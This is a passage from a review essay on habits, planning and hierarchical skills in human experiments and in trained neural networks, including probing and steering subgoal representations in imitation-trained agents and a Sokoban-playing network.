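A planner that chooses pairs now changes its first key, just as a planner that chooses single presses would. Only a person relying on a cached value would press left again. Morris and Cushman confirmed this in simulations with 1,000 agents of each type. Planners with stored pairs and agents with cached values both repeated the first key after a reward, regardless of the transition, when every win led to the same end point, but only the agents with cached values did so when each path had its own end point.

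In the first experiment, 96 people recruited online played 125 trials with these graded rewards. Higher rewards still made them more likely to repeat the first key regardless of the transition (coefficient 0.16), and their choices also showed the pattern of planning (0.29). Both signs of stored pairs appeared. After a higher reward and a repeated first key, people tended to repeat the second key on a different machine, and they were quicker when they did.

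The table compares the predictions of four accounts with what people did.

| Account | First key repeated after reward regardless of transition, all wins alike | The same, with graded rewards | Second key repeated on a different machine after reward and a repeated first key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, single presses only | No | No | No |
| Planner, single presses and pairs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Planned and cached values, single presses only | Yes | Yes | No |
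| Planned pairs, with planned and cached values for single presses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Morris and Cushman found that each increase in points made people more likely to repeat the first key. So people had not simplified the points into wins and losses, a simplification that would have brought back the original ambiguity.

A subtler possibility is that a stored pair keeps running through the final screen. The person would then credit the points to the pair without registering where they came from, and a planner would again look like a cached system. Morris and Cushman designed a second experiment to detect this. Every rare transition now led to the same red screen, where both keys paid the same. The planned values of the first keys became

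left = 0.8 × value of the green screen + 0.2 × value of the red screen

right = 0.8 × value of the yellow screen + 0.2 × value of the red screen

The red term is identical in both, so points earned on the red screen cannot change a planner's preference, whether it chooses single presses or pairs. However, earning more points on the red screen made the 197 participants more likely to repeat the key they had pressed first (coefficient 0.20).

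The red screen also helped to show how people chose pairs. If they chose by cached value, a good result on the red screen should strengthen the pair they had just used, and signs of a stored pair should appear on the next trial. Those signs were clear after common transitions but undetectable after red screens. The data favoured no effect after a red screen by a factor of 41 for choices but only 2.5 for reaction times, which is weak evidence, although the difference between common and rare transitions was reliable in both measures. People therefore seem to have selected pairs by planning and single presses partly by cached value.

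Dezfouli and Balleine had left open whether planned or cached values select a sequence. Morris and Cushman's result supports planning at the upper level, but it also means that planning is not the only influence on the choice. A stored pair of actions that planning favors may compete with a single press that was well rewarded in the past. In a global probe, a person might therefore respond only partly to a change in where the reward is, even though their choice of sequences was fully planned.

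The regression results are weaker evidence that cached values contribute than they appear to be. After a good result, a person in the second experiment might have repeated the key that had just led to the red screen because they believed it was likely to do so again, which would be planning with a mistaken model of the task. Morris and Cushman excluded 84 people who said afterwards that they had not believed what they were told about the red screen, but others may have acted on such beliefs without reporting them. Morris and Cushman therefore claim only that planned sequences cannot explain the behaviour that looks cached.

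The model fits also differed between the two experiments. In the first, the leading model, in which cached values influenced both pairs and single presses, had a probability of 0.60 of being the most common in the population, and a model with no sequences had a probability of 0.40. In the second, a model with planned pairs and partly cached single presses had a probability of over 0.99. Morris and Cushman give more weight to the patterns in people's choices than to the fits, and they designed the second experiment specifically to determine how people select pairs.

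Neither team made the reward less desirable, so participants presumably wanted the money throughout. The two-stage task tests whether people respond to changes in how to get an outcome, so a person could pass it by planning well towards something they no longer had reason to want.

### Habits that grow by repetition

The debate between cached values and sequences assumes that cached values are a good model of a habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* disputes this because cached learning is driven entirely by the worth of past outcomes, whereas habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* argues that the two-stage task may also be poorly suited to detecting habits because its odds keep changing, and adds that people's reliance on cached values in the task has not correlated with other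 measures of habit.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned the traditional view of habits, in which a stimulus triggers a response directly, into a computational model. In their model, a habit develops because the agent strengthens the actions it has recently taken. A minimal rule of this kind, for the action that the agent takes in response to a cue, is

strength ← strength + α × (1 − strength)

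The actions it does not take lose strength at the same rate. The rule contains no term for reward.

A person might press one key 100 times in response to a first cue, with 20% of presses rewarded, and another key 20 times in response to a second cue, with 80% rewarded. With α = 0.02 and a starting strength of zero, the first habit reaches a strength of 0.87 and the second only 0.33. Cached values learned at the same rate would average about 0.17 for the first and 0.27 for the second, reversing the order. An experimenter can therefore tell the two kinds of learning apart by varying practice and reward separately.

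*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces this idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. More than a century ago, he proposed a "law of exercise", that people tend to repeat actions regardless of reward, alongside his better-known law that reward strengthens actions.

Dezfouli and Balleine's participants tended to repeat their first key whatever the result of the previous trial. Dezfouli and Balleine, like Morris and Cushman, gave their models a separate term for this tendency, so a habit of pure repetition could have been present in both experiments without counting as evidence for either account. Such a habit does not directly explain why a win increases the tendency, because it strengthens the chosen key equally after a win and a loss. It might do so indirectly, since the keys that have recently led to wins are also the ones people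 have recently pressed.

Repetition and chunking are compatible. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* models a habit as a whole sequence and finds that only repetition strengthens it, by an amount that depends on how often the person has performed it. But the model assumes that the habit is a sequence, so its success does not show that a sequence describes the behaviour better than a series of single habits.

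For a two-level agent, whether a skill depends on a cached value or on repetition matters most after an outcome is devalued. A skill with its own cached value would weaken with each bad result, whereas a skill that grows by repetition would get stronger each time the agent performed it, even if the outcome was worthless. It would fade only if the upper level stopped choosing it.

### Practice that did not produce habits

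If repetition builds habits, people who practise for longer should respond less to devaluation. Only one published study had found this in people when *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* appeared in 2018. In that 2009 study, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks and then let them eat their fill of one. People with one day of training worked less for that snack afterwards, but people with three days kept working for it.

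*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments. In two, people responded to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise. A third used rewards, and the last two repeated the snack experiment. In the shock experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a white square signalled a shock to the wrist on the same side. Some had 2 training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which made the response on that side pointless, and counted how often each group still pressed that pedal.

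Extra training did not produce stronger habits in any of the five experiments. Each group had at least 24 people, more than in the original study, but samples of that size could miss a small effect. The difference in training was also modest in some tasks, and 33 trials may be too few to form a habit.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that two later teams also failed to reproduce the snack result but interpreted the failure in the opposite way. Most people in both training groups had kept responding for the devalued food, so these teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day and that longer training has no further effect.

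Vázquez-Millán and colleagues find this implausible, because three days of practice should still leave a stronger habit than one day. They suspect instead that many participants still wanted the food. Participants knew they didn't have to eat their winnings right away, so even someone who was full had reason to keep earning snacks for later. Others might have stopped eating before they were full, or pressed keys because they were bored.

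Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced snacks with money in their own experiment for this reason. Most of the students then responded in a goal-directed way, but the researchers had predicted that all of them would form a single goal-directed group. The better devaluation reduced the number of apparent habits but did not eliminate them.

Checking that a devaluation worked on average is not enough, because a group's mean rating of a food can fall substantially even if some people still want it as much as before. In a test for two levels, someone who still wants the food would choose the sequence that leads to it and then complete that sequence, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the person's upper level did not plan.

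The failures to induce habits create the opposite risk. A person who has practised a sequence without forming a skill will plan every step and respond to devaluation throughout. This would count against the two-level account only if the experimenter had independent evidence that the person had formed one, such as faster presses when the order is familiar.

### Habits under time pressure

Practice may also build habits that people suppress when they have time to think. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that supports this explanation. One group practised matching four signals to four keys for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. The first group pressed the old keys more often than the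 second when people had to answer quickly, but the groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

The paper's own experiment set a practised sequence against a choice between rewards. The 100 participants had 600 milliseconds on each trial to press the key that matched a lit box. In half the blocks, the boxes lit up in a repeating sequence of 12 that participants had not been told about. They became faster and more accurate in those blocks than in blocks without a repeating sequence. On about 15% of trials, two boxes lit up and participants had to choose between them. Two of the four boxes paid 80% of the time and the other two paid 20%, and everyone knew which were better.

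By the second day, the sequence was clearly influencing these choices. People chose the better box 84.0% of the time in blocks without a repeating order, 90.7% when the better box was also next in the sequence, and 68.1% when the sequence led to the worse box. The gap between the last two figures had more than doubled since the first day. It was also larger for people who gained more speed from the sequence, a sign that they had learned it (correlation 0.54).

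Still, people chose the better box in about two thirds of trials where the sequence led to the worse one. If a skill ran to completion regardless of value, they should have pressed the sequence's key almost every time. The appearance of a second box may have interrupted the sequence and created a choice point, which would fit an upper level that steps in when something unusual happens. The paper considers this possibility and notes that Dezfouli and Balleine's original model does not cover it, because in that model a sequence runs to its end once chosen.

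A step-by-step blend of planning and habit seems to fit the 68.1% more easily. But such a blend also predicts that habit should have the most influence when both boxes pay equally well, because planning then gives no reason to prefer either. Instead, when both boxes paid well, people chose the sequence's box 50.1% of the time, about what chance would give. When both paid badly, they chose it 64.2% of the time and took longer, about 415 milliseconds instead of about 370. The paper tentatively suggests that people first try to settle such a tie by comparing the rewards, and fall back on the sequence only when time is running out. This explanation came after the results and still needs to be tested.

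In *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, a 2025 Cognitive Science Society conference paper, Oh and Collins designed a task to get people to relax their control without a strict deadline. Participants moved a figure from outside a maze to its centre and then into one of four arms at random, learning the correct key for each location. They practised with an orange figure for either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned a second set of rules for a blue figure that swapped the correct keys for two of the arms.

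In the test, orange and blue trials alternated at random. The figure showed its colour only at the start of each trial, then turned black, so people had to remember which rules applied. Once in an arm, they could press keys freely for three seconds without feedback. Oh and Collins counted slips, which were presses that would have been correct for the other colour. After subtracting an estimate of random errors, they calculated

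habit index = slip rate on blue trials − slip rate on orange trials

A positive index means that the more practised orange rules intruded on blue trials more than the blue rules intruded on orange trials. Between half a second and one second after participants reached the arm, the index was 0.17 higher in the group with 600 training trials than in the group with 200 (p = 0.009). In the last half-second the groups did not differ detectably.

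Much of the early difference came from orange trials, where the group with more practice made fewer slips. They made more slips on blue trials, but not significantly more (p = 0.154). The evidence is therefore stronger that extra practice made the old rules easier to apply when they were correct than that it made people apply them when they were wrong. Oh and Collins excluded 49% of the people who would otherwise have qualified, often for pressing keys indiscriminately. When they introduced a small penalty for wrong presses in a later experiment, far fewer people did this, but the effect of practice became harder to detect.

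Oh and Collins propose that a habit is an overtrained policy that a person uses to pursue a goal. In their account, people select the policy that suits the figure's colour, but the more practised policy interferes while they carry it out. People's later presses were more accurate, although they had received no feedback and had not seen the colour again. Many of them must therefore still have remembered the colour when they slipped, so forgetting which rules to use does not fully explain their early errors.

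This proposal is close to a planned choice among learned skills, but its model does not require the person to follow one policy to completion. The model represents each set of rules as a table of cached values and mixes the two tables at every press, with weights that change over the three seconds. A single-level agent that remembered the colour and blended two sets of cached values would behave in the same way.

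## Human evidence that habit can choose the goal

In the road-crossing example, a person plans where to eat and leaves the crossing to habit. Habit could instead choose the goal, and the person could plan how to reach it. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates this with an experienced journalist. Getting interviews was valuable yesterday and probably will be today, so a cached value is a good guide to whether she should pursue that goal. But interviewing a president takes different steps from interviewing a political dissident, so she has to plan each interview afresh.

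The argument for this arrangement is that a planner cannot evaluate every goal. An experiment may have only a few possible goals, but in ordinary life a person could pursue an enormous number. Cached values narrow the search to goals that have led to reward in similar situations.

### A reward reached by accident

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested this idea with modified versions of the two-stage task. In the version that Kool and colleagues describe, people chose on each trial between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually led to a red one, so each choice showed which state the person was aiming for. Each action also had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

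Suppose someone chooses action 1, arrives at green by accident, and wins. For illustration, let green come up 20% of the time, let every state start with a value of 0.4, and let the learning rate be 0.5. Green's value rises to 0.7, and a planner values all four actions equally:

planned value of any action = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46

The win gives a planner no reason to prefer blue to red. If the next trial offers actions 3 and 4, an agent that caches values for single actions has no preference either, because it credited the win to action 1. But an agent that caches values for goals credits the win to blue, the goal it was pursuing. Its value for blue rises to 0.7 while red stays at 0.4, so it prefers action 3, even though it did not take that action on the winning trial.

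Kool and colleagues report this effect in people across several experiments. Neither correct planning nor habits tied to single actions can explain it. A stored pair of actions can't either, because a pair that begins with action 1 can't begin with action 3.

Two other explanations are harder to rule out from the design alone. First, people might be planning with a mistaken model in which green yields more reward after an attempt to reach blue. Second, they might treat actions 1 and 3 as similar because both lead to blue, so that credit for one spreads to the other. The cached value would then belong to a group of actions, and people would not need to choose blue first and then work out how to reach it.

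The task also required very little planning, since people only had to remember which available action led to blue and never had to find an unfamiliar route. The result is good evidence that cached values can attach to something more general than a single action. It is weaker evidence that people combine a habitual choice of goal with flexible planning, and it does not show whether they would keep pursuing a goal that had become worthless.

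### Planning part of the way

Cached values can also come in at the far end of a plan. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people look a limited number of steps ahead and use a cached value for everything beyond that. They call this strategy plan-until-habit. For an agent that looks one step ahead, the value of an action is

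value = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [reward + γ × highest cached value in s′]

An agent that plans no steps ahead relies entirely on cached values, while one that can search to the end of the task is a full planner.

Keramati and colleagues tested this with a three-stage task. A first choice led to one of two middle states, and a second choice led from there to one of four end states. Each choice had its common result 70% of the time and its rare result 30%. Only one end state held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials on average before moving.

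After a reward, three kinds of agent should differ in whether they repeat their first choice:

| First transition, then second | Full planning | One step, then cached values | Cached values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

The full planner aims for the end state that held the reward, while the agent that looks one step ahead aims for the middle state it passed through, whichever end state followed.

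Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another 15 had 700 milliseconds. Both groups showed signs of full planning, but the signs were weaker under time pressure, after both rewarded trials (p = 0.011) and unrewarded ones (p = 0.027). The one-step pattern was stronger under time pressure after rewarded trials (p = 0.034), but not after unrewarded ones (p = 0.9).

The models that best fitted both groups' first choices combined full planning with the one-step strategy and had no purely cached component. The one-step strategy had more weight in the group under time pressure. Ignoring everything beyond the first step would not explain the results. No reward came that early, so both first choices would have looked worthless.

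The groups were small, and one of the four direct comparisons showed no difference. Still, most of the comparisons and the model fits suggest that time pressure makes people plan less far ahead.

An agent that plans this way should respond to devaluation in the opposite order from one with reflexive skills. In the corridor example, suppose the agent looks two actions ahead and the experimenter makes the food worthless while the agent is elsewhere. At the junction, the food is four actions away, so the agent relies on a cached value learned when the food was worth 10, and it enters the corridor. Two steps later, the food is close enough for the agent's search to reach, and the agent stops going forward. It may then hover in the corridor, because the cached values for the places behind it are also out of date.

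*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* adds that planning should become gradually shallower with training, because planning helps less once the cached values are accurate. Devaluation would then affect only the last few steps before the outcome. This could help explain why Garr and Delamater's rats hesitated before the first press after shorter training but before the second press after long training, although that experiment did not test planning depth.

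### Options that come to mind

Habit could play a smaller part in choosing goals by suggesting a few for the planner to compare. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested this in nine experiments with 3,972 people.

A simulation first showed why an agent might benefit from using cached values to choose which actions to evaluate. The agent had 1,000 possible actions and a budget of 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in the current situation took one unit, and performing an action took 25. The agent could evaluate every action and act once, or use cached values alone and act 41 times. Unless the cached values were perfectly accurate, it earned the most by evaluating only the 2 to 12 actions with the highest cached values.

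In the first experiment, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They chose a dinner, then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once. The 185 people in the analysis rated each food for how much they generally liked it and how well it suited that evening. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking but only 49% for suitability. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability.

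In a later experiment, how much people generally liked a food was a much better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they said they ate it (standardised coefficients of 0.34 and 0.12). The theory that habits grow by repetition might suggest instead that people would think of the foods they ate most often.

Ratings of liking are only an indirect measure of cached value, so Morris and colleagues also created values in the laboratory by teaching people that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. People then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, a task in which the points were irrelevant. In three experiments with over 300 people each, months worth more points were more likely to come to mind, but the points had no detectable effect on which of those months people chose.

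The effect on what came to mind was small, and in a larger experiment it appeared when the months had earned people points but not when they had taken points away. People were also somewhat more likely to think of the very worst months, so value is not the only influence. All nine experiments relied on people's memory of what they had considered.

Another experiment asked some people which meal they would most like someone to cook for them, and others which they would least like. Liked foods came to mind for people choosing their least favourite over six times as often as disliked foods did for people choosing their favourite. This could be partly because people know more meals they like than meals they dislike. A version with months found a difference in the same direction, but it was significant in only one of two datasets.

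An agent that chooses this way can pass an ordinary devaluation test and still choose its goals partly by habit. Suppose it considers only the two goals with the highest cached values, food at 10 and water at 8. If the food becomes worthless, the agent works out its present value and chooses water. But if salt has a cached value of 2 and is now worth 12, the agent still chooses water because it never considers salt. To detect this, an experimenter should devalue a favoured outcome and also make a neglected one more valuable, without drawing attention to the neglected one at the moment of choice.

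### A worthless goal and a blocked route

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who heads for his usual entrance even though he knows it is closed for renovation. When he realises his mistake, he turns towards an open door. In their account, familiar surroundings trigger the usual route, and deliberate pursuit of a goal takes over when he meets the obstacle.

Suppose a man normally values going to the office at 8 and working in the library at 5, with the effort of getting to the library already subtracted. The time and effort of using the usual office entrance subtract 1, and those of using another entrance subtract 2. If he chooses his goal by planning but walks there by habit, he will go to the library when he learns that there is nothing to do at the office, because going to the office is now worth 0 − 1 = −1. If the office is still worth visiting but the usual entrance is closed,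 he may walk to the closed door before he changes course.

If he chooses his goal by cached value but plans his route, he will go straight to the open entrance. He will do this even when there is nothing to do at the office, because the office's cached value is still 8. If the usual door is closed, he will spend 2 instead of 1 on a pointless trip because he can find another way in.

An agent with a cached goal may also overlook the cost of a new route. If the only open entrance cost 6, the office would be worth 8 − 6 = 2 even on a normal day, and the library would be the better choice. An agent that picks its goal before considering the route will still set out for the office, then find the lowest-cost way to get there.

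A few wasted visits would lower the office's cached value until he preferred the library. Because the value is attached to the goal, he would stop using all of the office's entrances, including those he did not try on the wasted visits. An experimenter might mistake this for planning.

Blocking the route and devaluing the goal together could give a misleading result. An obstacle might make the professor reconsider whether he needs to go to the office, as well as how to get in. If he then turned back, he could have originally chosen the goal by habit and evaluated it only because of the obstacle. A comparison group should face the devaluation without the obstacle.

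*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people persisted in trying to avoid punishment in a task where they also sought rewards. Similar persistence could arise if people repeat a goal because they recently pursued it, without relying on any cached estimate of its value.

A cached goal can also lose value without any new experience of pursuing it. In an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto, described by Kool and colleagues, people learned that action A led to more reward than action B. They then learned separately that the state after A was worse than the state after B. When they returned to the first choice, they shifted towards B, even though they knew that only the first action now counted.

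A distracting task reduced the shift if people did it while learning about the later states, but not if they did it during the final choice. When people had been distracted, a short rest before the final choice increased the shift. Kool and colleagues conclude that people mentally rehearsed the task and used the rehearsal to update cached values. Someone who avoids a devalued goal after a break may therefore be using cached values rather than planning. Distraction during a global probe could help tell these apart, because it should disrupt planning but leave already updated cached values intact.

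### More than two levels

The two arrangements are compatible in principle, because each level can use either cached or planned values to select among the options below it. Kool and colleagues describe a person who habitually checks the traffic report before leaving work, but may have to search for a radio station that carries it. The person then uses the report to plan a route home. If the route includes a practised stretch, habit selects the goal of checking the report, planning selects the route, and a learned skill carries out the practised stretch.

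There is also a theoretical reason to expect some habit near the top of the hierarchy. If an agent needs a demanding calculation to decide whether planning is worthwhile, it spends much of the effort it was trying to save. Kool and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent learns from experience how well planning and habit have worked, taking into account the effort each requires. Morris (2022), in *Habits of thought*, extends the same kind of learning from actions to mental operations. An agent could then decide out of habit to plan, and still evaluate its options carefully when planning.

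The evidence that these levels coexist in one person is incomplete. In Morris and Cushman's experiments, cached values seemed to affect single presses that competed with planned sequences, but they did not determine the planner's goal.

Keramati and colleagues' results count against a large role for cached goals in their task. They point out that if a reward simply strengthened the goal a person was pursuing, the person should repeat the first choice after a reward, regardless of the transitions. The best models of people's first choices had no component with that pattern. But with only two possible first choices, people had little need to narrow down their goals by habit. Kool and colleagues say it is unclear whether people use the different combinations of planning and habit at the same time or switch between them to suit the task.

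A direct test could train people to choose among several goals, plan a route to each, and use a well-practised sequence of key presses along the way. On separate trials, the experimenter would then make a goal worthless, block a route, or change one key mid-sequence. People who choose goals by habit, plan their routes, and press the keys by habit should still choose the worthless goal, find a way around the block, and press the old key. Kool and colleagues predict that larger rewards should make people rely less on habit when choosing goals. If larger rewards made people abandon the worthless goal but they still pressed the old key, that would suggest that goal choice and key presses are controlled separately.

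## Evidence from inside trained neural networks

Behaviour alone cannot show for certain whether an agent has two levels or a single policy with memory. In an artificial network, an experimenter can test this more directly by recording and overwriting any internal value while the agent acts.

### Reading a subgoal and changing it

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer its state is a list of numbers, called activations. Suppose an agent walks between coloured squares, and an experimenter wants to know whether the network represents the colour it is heading for, which is its current subgoal. The experimenter records the activations on many walks, labels each moment with the right colour, and trains a linear probe to predict the label. The probe gives each colour a score:

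score(colour) = sum over activations of (weight for that colour × activation)

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The network itself does not change.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the subgoal, but not that the network uses that information. For example, a network might have three activations, which are (1, 0, 1) when the agent is walking to red and (0, 1, 0) when it is walking to blue. Only the third affects the agent's movements. The first two are a by-product of recognising the scene, but a probe could read the colour from them perfectly. If an experimenter swapped those two during a walk to red, the probe's output would change to blue, but the agent would still arrive at red.

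The second method is therefore to change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. If the agent then turns towards blue, those activations affect its actions.

This method has a weakness too, because a large enough change could make the network produce a behaviour by a route it never uses on its own. The evidence is stronger if the change is simple and works in situations the experimenter did not use to find it.

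### Subgoals in networks trained to imitate

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, used both methods at Google in two simulated worlds. One is a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. In the other, the agent controls the eight joints of a four-legged robot, called the ant, to move it across a smaller grid with four coloured cells. The colours and walls change position in every episode. A task is a list of colours to visit in order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode.

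The researchers first collected records of expert agents carrying out short tasks. The records contained what each expert observed and did, but no rewards or description of its goal. The researchers then trained networks to predict the expert's next action and, as a secondary task, its next observation. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of text.

In the grid world, the eight colours formed four fixed pairs, and visiting one pair counted as one subgoal. An expert in a given cell might be heading for any of the four pairs, so a network can predict the expert's next step better if it infers the subgoal from the steps so far.

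Linear probes suggest that the networks did this. In a six-layer network, the probes' accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through. Guessing among four pairs would give about 25%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the first steps towards a red cell may also be the first steps towards a green one. As a route made the expert's destination clearer, the probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal.

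To change the subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues added what they call an internal controller at one layer:

new activations = activations + U × activations

U is a fixed table of numbers. The researchers trained one such table, or controller, for each subgoal, using records labelled with the correct subgoals, and left the rest of the network frozen. They then gave the network a new task and switched the controllers on in the right order.

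In the grid world, each of the 16 training tasks consisted of three pairs of colours, while the new task consisted of six. With the colours numbered 0 to 7, its order was 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3, and none of the five transitions between these pairs occurs in any training task. The ant also had to visit more colours than in training, in an unfamiliar order. Kobayashi and colleagues report that controllers near the middle of the network achieved a high success rate in both worlds without the network being retrained.

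Probes could decode the subgoal from the middle layers onwards, but controllers that changed it worked best in the middle layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network turns a subgoal into a particular movement gradually, over several layers. If so, a change close to the output comes too late to redirect the agent.

With one controller switched on, the network heads for the same subgoal wherever it is. The controller is the same in every episode, so it cannot store a path around walls that keep moving, and the frozen network must do much of the navigation. In the options framework, this is a closed-loop skill, not an open-loop chunk. However, the researchers chose each skill themselves and decided when to move on to the next.

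### A switch between skills

Kobayashi and colleagues next added a second network, the metacontroller, to take over both decisions. At each step it proposes a code, a short list of numbers that a further component turns into a controller. A switch with a value between 0 and 1 determines whether the proposal takes effect:

current code = switch × proposed code + (1 − switch) × previous code

When the switch is at 0, the network keeps the previous code and continues with the same subgoal. When it is at 1, the new code replaces the old one.

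The metacontroller learned from experts' records without subgoal labels, by improving the frozen network's predictions of the next action. During training it had access to each whole record, including the future, because an expert's subgoal may become clear only near the end of a route. A penalty limited how much of that information it could pass on. The switch used only the past, so it could still operate when the future was unknown.

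After training, the switch stayed close to 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert changed subgoal. Training did not directly reward the switch for firing rarely. The parts correspond closely to those of an option: the frozen network under one code is the skill, the switch is the termination rule, and whatever selects the next code is the upper-level policy.

The researchers also tested whether a code keeps its meaning in new surroundings, by taking codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour and imposing them in other layouts. Imposing "go to blue" at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. In another test, the ant had to go directly from colour 0 to colour 1, which it had never done in training. Imposing the right code raised its success rate from 10% to 24%.

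These codes evidently influence where the ant goes, but most attempts still failed. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes came from different layouts and from a noisy sampling process. In some runs the ant turned away from one colour to go to another, so a new code can redirect a route already under way. If this agent completes its routes regardless of what they lead to, it must be because of when the switch fires, not because the skill cannot stop. The value of a colour never changed in the records, so the switch could not have learned to fire after such a change.

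### When rewards are too rare to learn from

The last experiments gave a reward only when the agent completed the whole test sequence. The agent succeeded about once in a million attempts when it sampled actions one at a time from the network that had learned to imitate the experts. An ordinary reinforcement learning method, adapted from one used on language models, learned nothing within a million episodes because it had almost no successes to learn from. The network mostly reproduced sequences from its training and did not combine subgoals in new ways.

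The odds improve greatly if the agent explores by choosing subgoals. An agent that picked one of the four pairs at random, six times in a row, would get the right order about once in 4,096 attempts, if it completed every route it started. Kobayashi and colleagues' method, internal RL, explores this way. A new policy reads the network's activations and selects a code each time the switch fires, and only this policy learns from the reward. The method reached a high success rate in both worlds, though the ant-world scores are relative to expert agents that completed only 70% of the test tasks themselves.

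Another version of the metacontroller had to choose a new code at every step. It too was at first far more successful than ordinary sampling, but it did not improve. Nachum and colleagues had found that hierarchy helped their robots mainly by improving exploration. Here, exploring well was not enough, because the agent also had to work out which choices had led to the reward. That is easier with a few long-lasting choices than with many short ones.

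The structure disappeared when the researchers trained the metacontroller and the network together. In most settings, the switch then fired only once, at the start, and a single code covered the whole task. Internal RL with these metacontrollers had a success rate close to zero. This resembles the collapse in which one option takes over an entire task, and it happened even though the joint training succeeded on its own objective. The likely reason is that a network that is still being trained may learn to produce a complete route from one code, whereas a frozen network responds only to the kind of subgoal it has already learned.

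Kobayashi and colleagues also varied how much information the metacontroller could pass on. When they kept the network frozen, predictions improved abruptly at the point where the switches began to line up with the subgoals, but there was no such jump when they trained the network and metacontroller together. This suggests that the original network's activations were organised by subgoal before the metacontroller was added.

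### What the researchers supplied

The researchers constructed the tasks so that the experts pursued subgoals in sequence, and representing those subgoals would help a network predict the experts' behaviour. Text written by people, or a robot's experience of a house, may not divide so neatly into subgoals. The network still represented subgoals when the experts' moves contained a fair amount of random error, but the metacontroller became worse at finding skills as the errors increased.

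The upper level was also an addition. Without it, the network had skills and some record of which one was in progress, but it almost never combined the skills in a new order to reach a reward. The results are therefore much better evidence that a trained network contains skills than that it contains a drive.

Internal RL also doesn't provide the kind of drive that a devaluation test would detect. Its upper-level policy learns from past reward which codes to choose and receives no information about what each colour is worth now, so internal RL is among the agents that choose their skills by cached value.

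The networks were also small, with at most eight layers and 256 activations in each layer's main state. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their method's advantage over others was shown in a controlled setting, and they leave larger models and tasks for future work.

### Plans in a network trained by reward

In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, the networks learned about subgoals by imitating agents that already had them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned from reward alone. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Thinking ahead helps because one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

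The network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before every move. The researchers trained it on 250 million moves and did not give it a model of the game for searching through future positions.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". A probe that used only the 32 activations belonging to a square did far better than one that received the board itself. A probe may be able to work out the answer from the board alone, so the large gap suggests that the network had already computed the answer.

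Across the whole board, the decoded directions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop over the rounds of computation. In one puzzle, the network replaced a short route that would not work with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. It built paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and developed several paths at once.

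These observations are qualitative, and the paths often had flaws, such as a missing step. Intervention again provides stronger evidence. By altering the agent's representation of its plan, Bush and colleagues could steer it into forming and carrying out a different one. The plans also emerged at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better when given extra time to compute.

The term "model-free" therefore describes how this network learned, not necessarily how it acts. A network trained only by reward can still work out the consequences of its moves when choosing them. That does not establish that it would pass a devaluation test. Putting a box on a target was worth the same throughout training, so training did not require the network to represent that value separately from the plan. If one target stopped counting, the network could respond only if its input indicated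 the change.

The Sokoban plans also do not show two levels. They include both the pushes that solve the puzzle and the steps between pushes, and the network can revise its plans as it goes, as a single-level planner would. An experimenter could test whether the network commits to a push once it has started by altering the plan once while the player is halfway through pushing a box along a corridor and once just after the box arrives. A network that runs its pushes as skills should respond more slowly to the first change than to the second.

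### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes recovered some information about the next four tokens from a language model's activations. On its own, this is weak evidence of a plan, since many phrases are predictable once they have begun.

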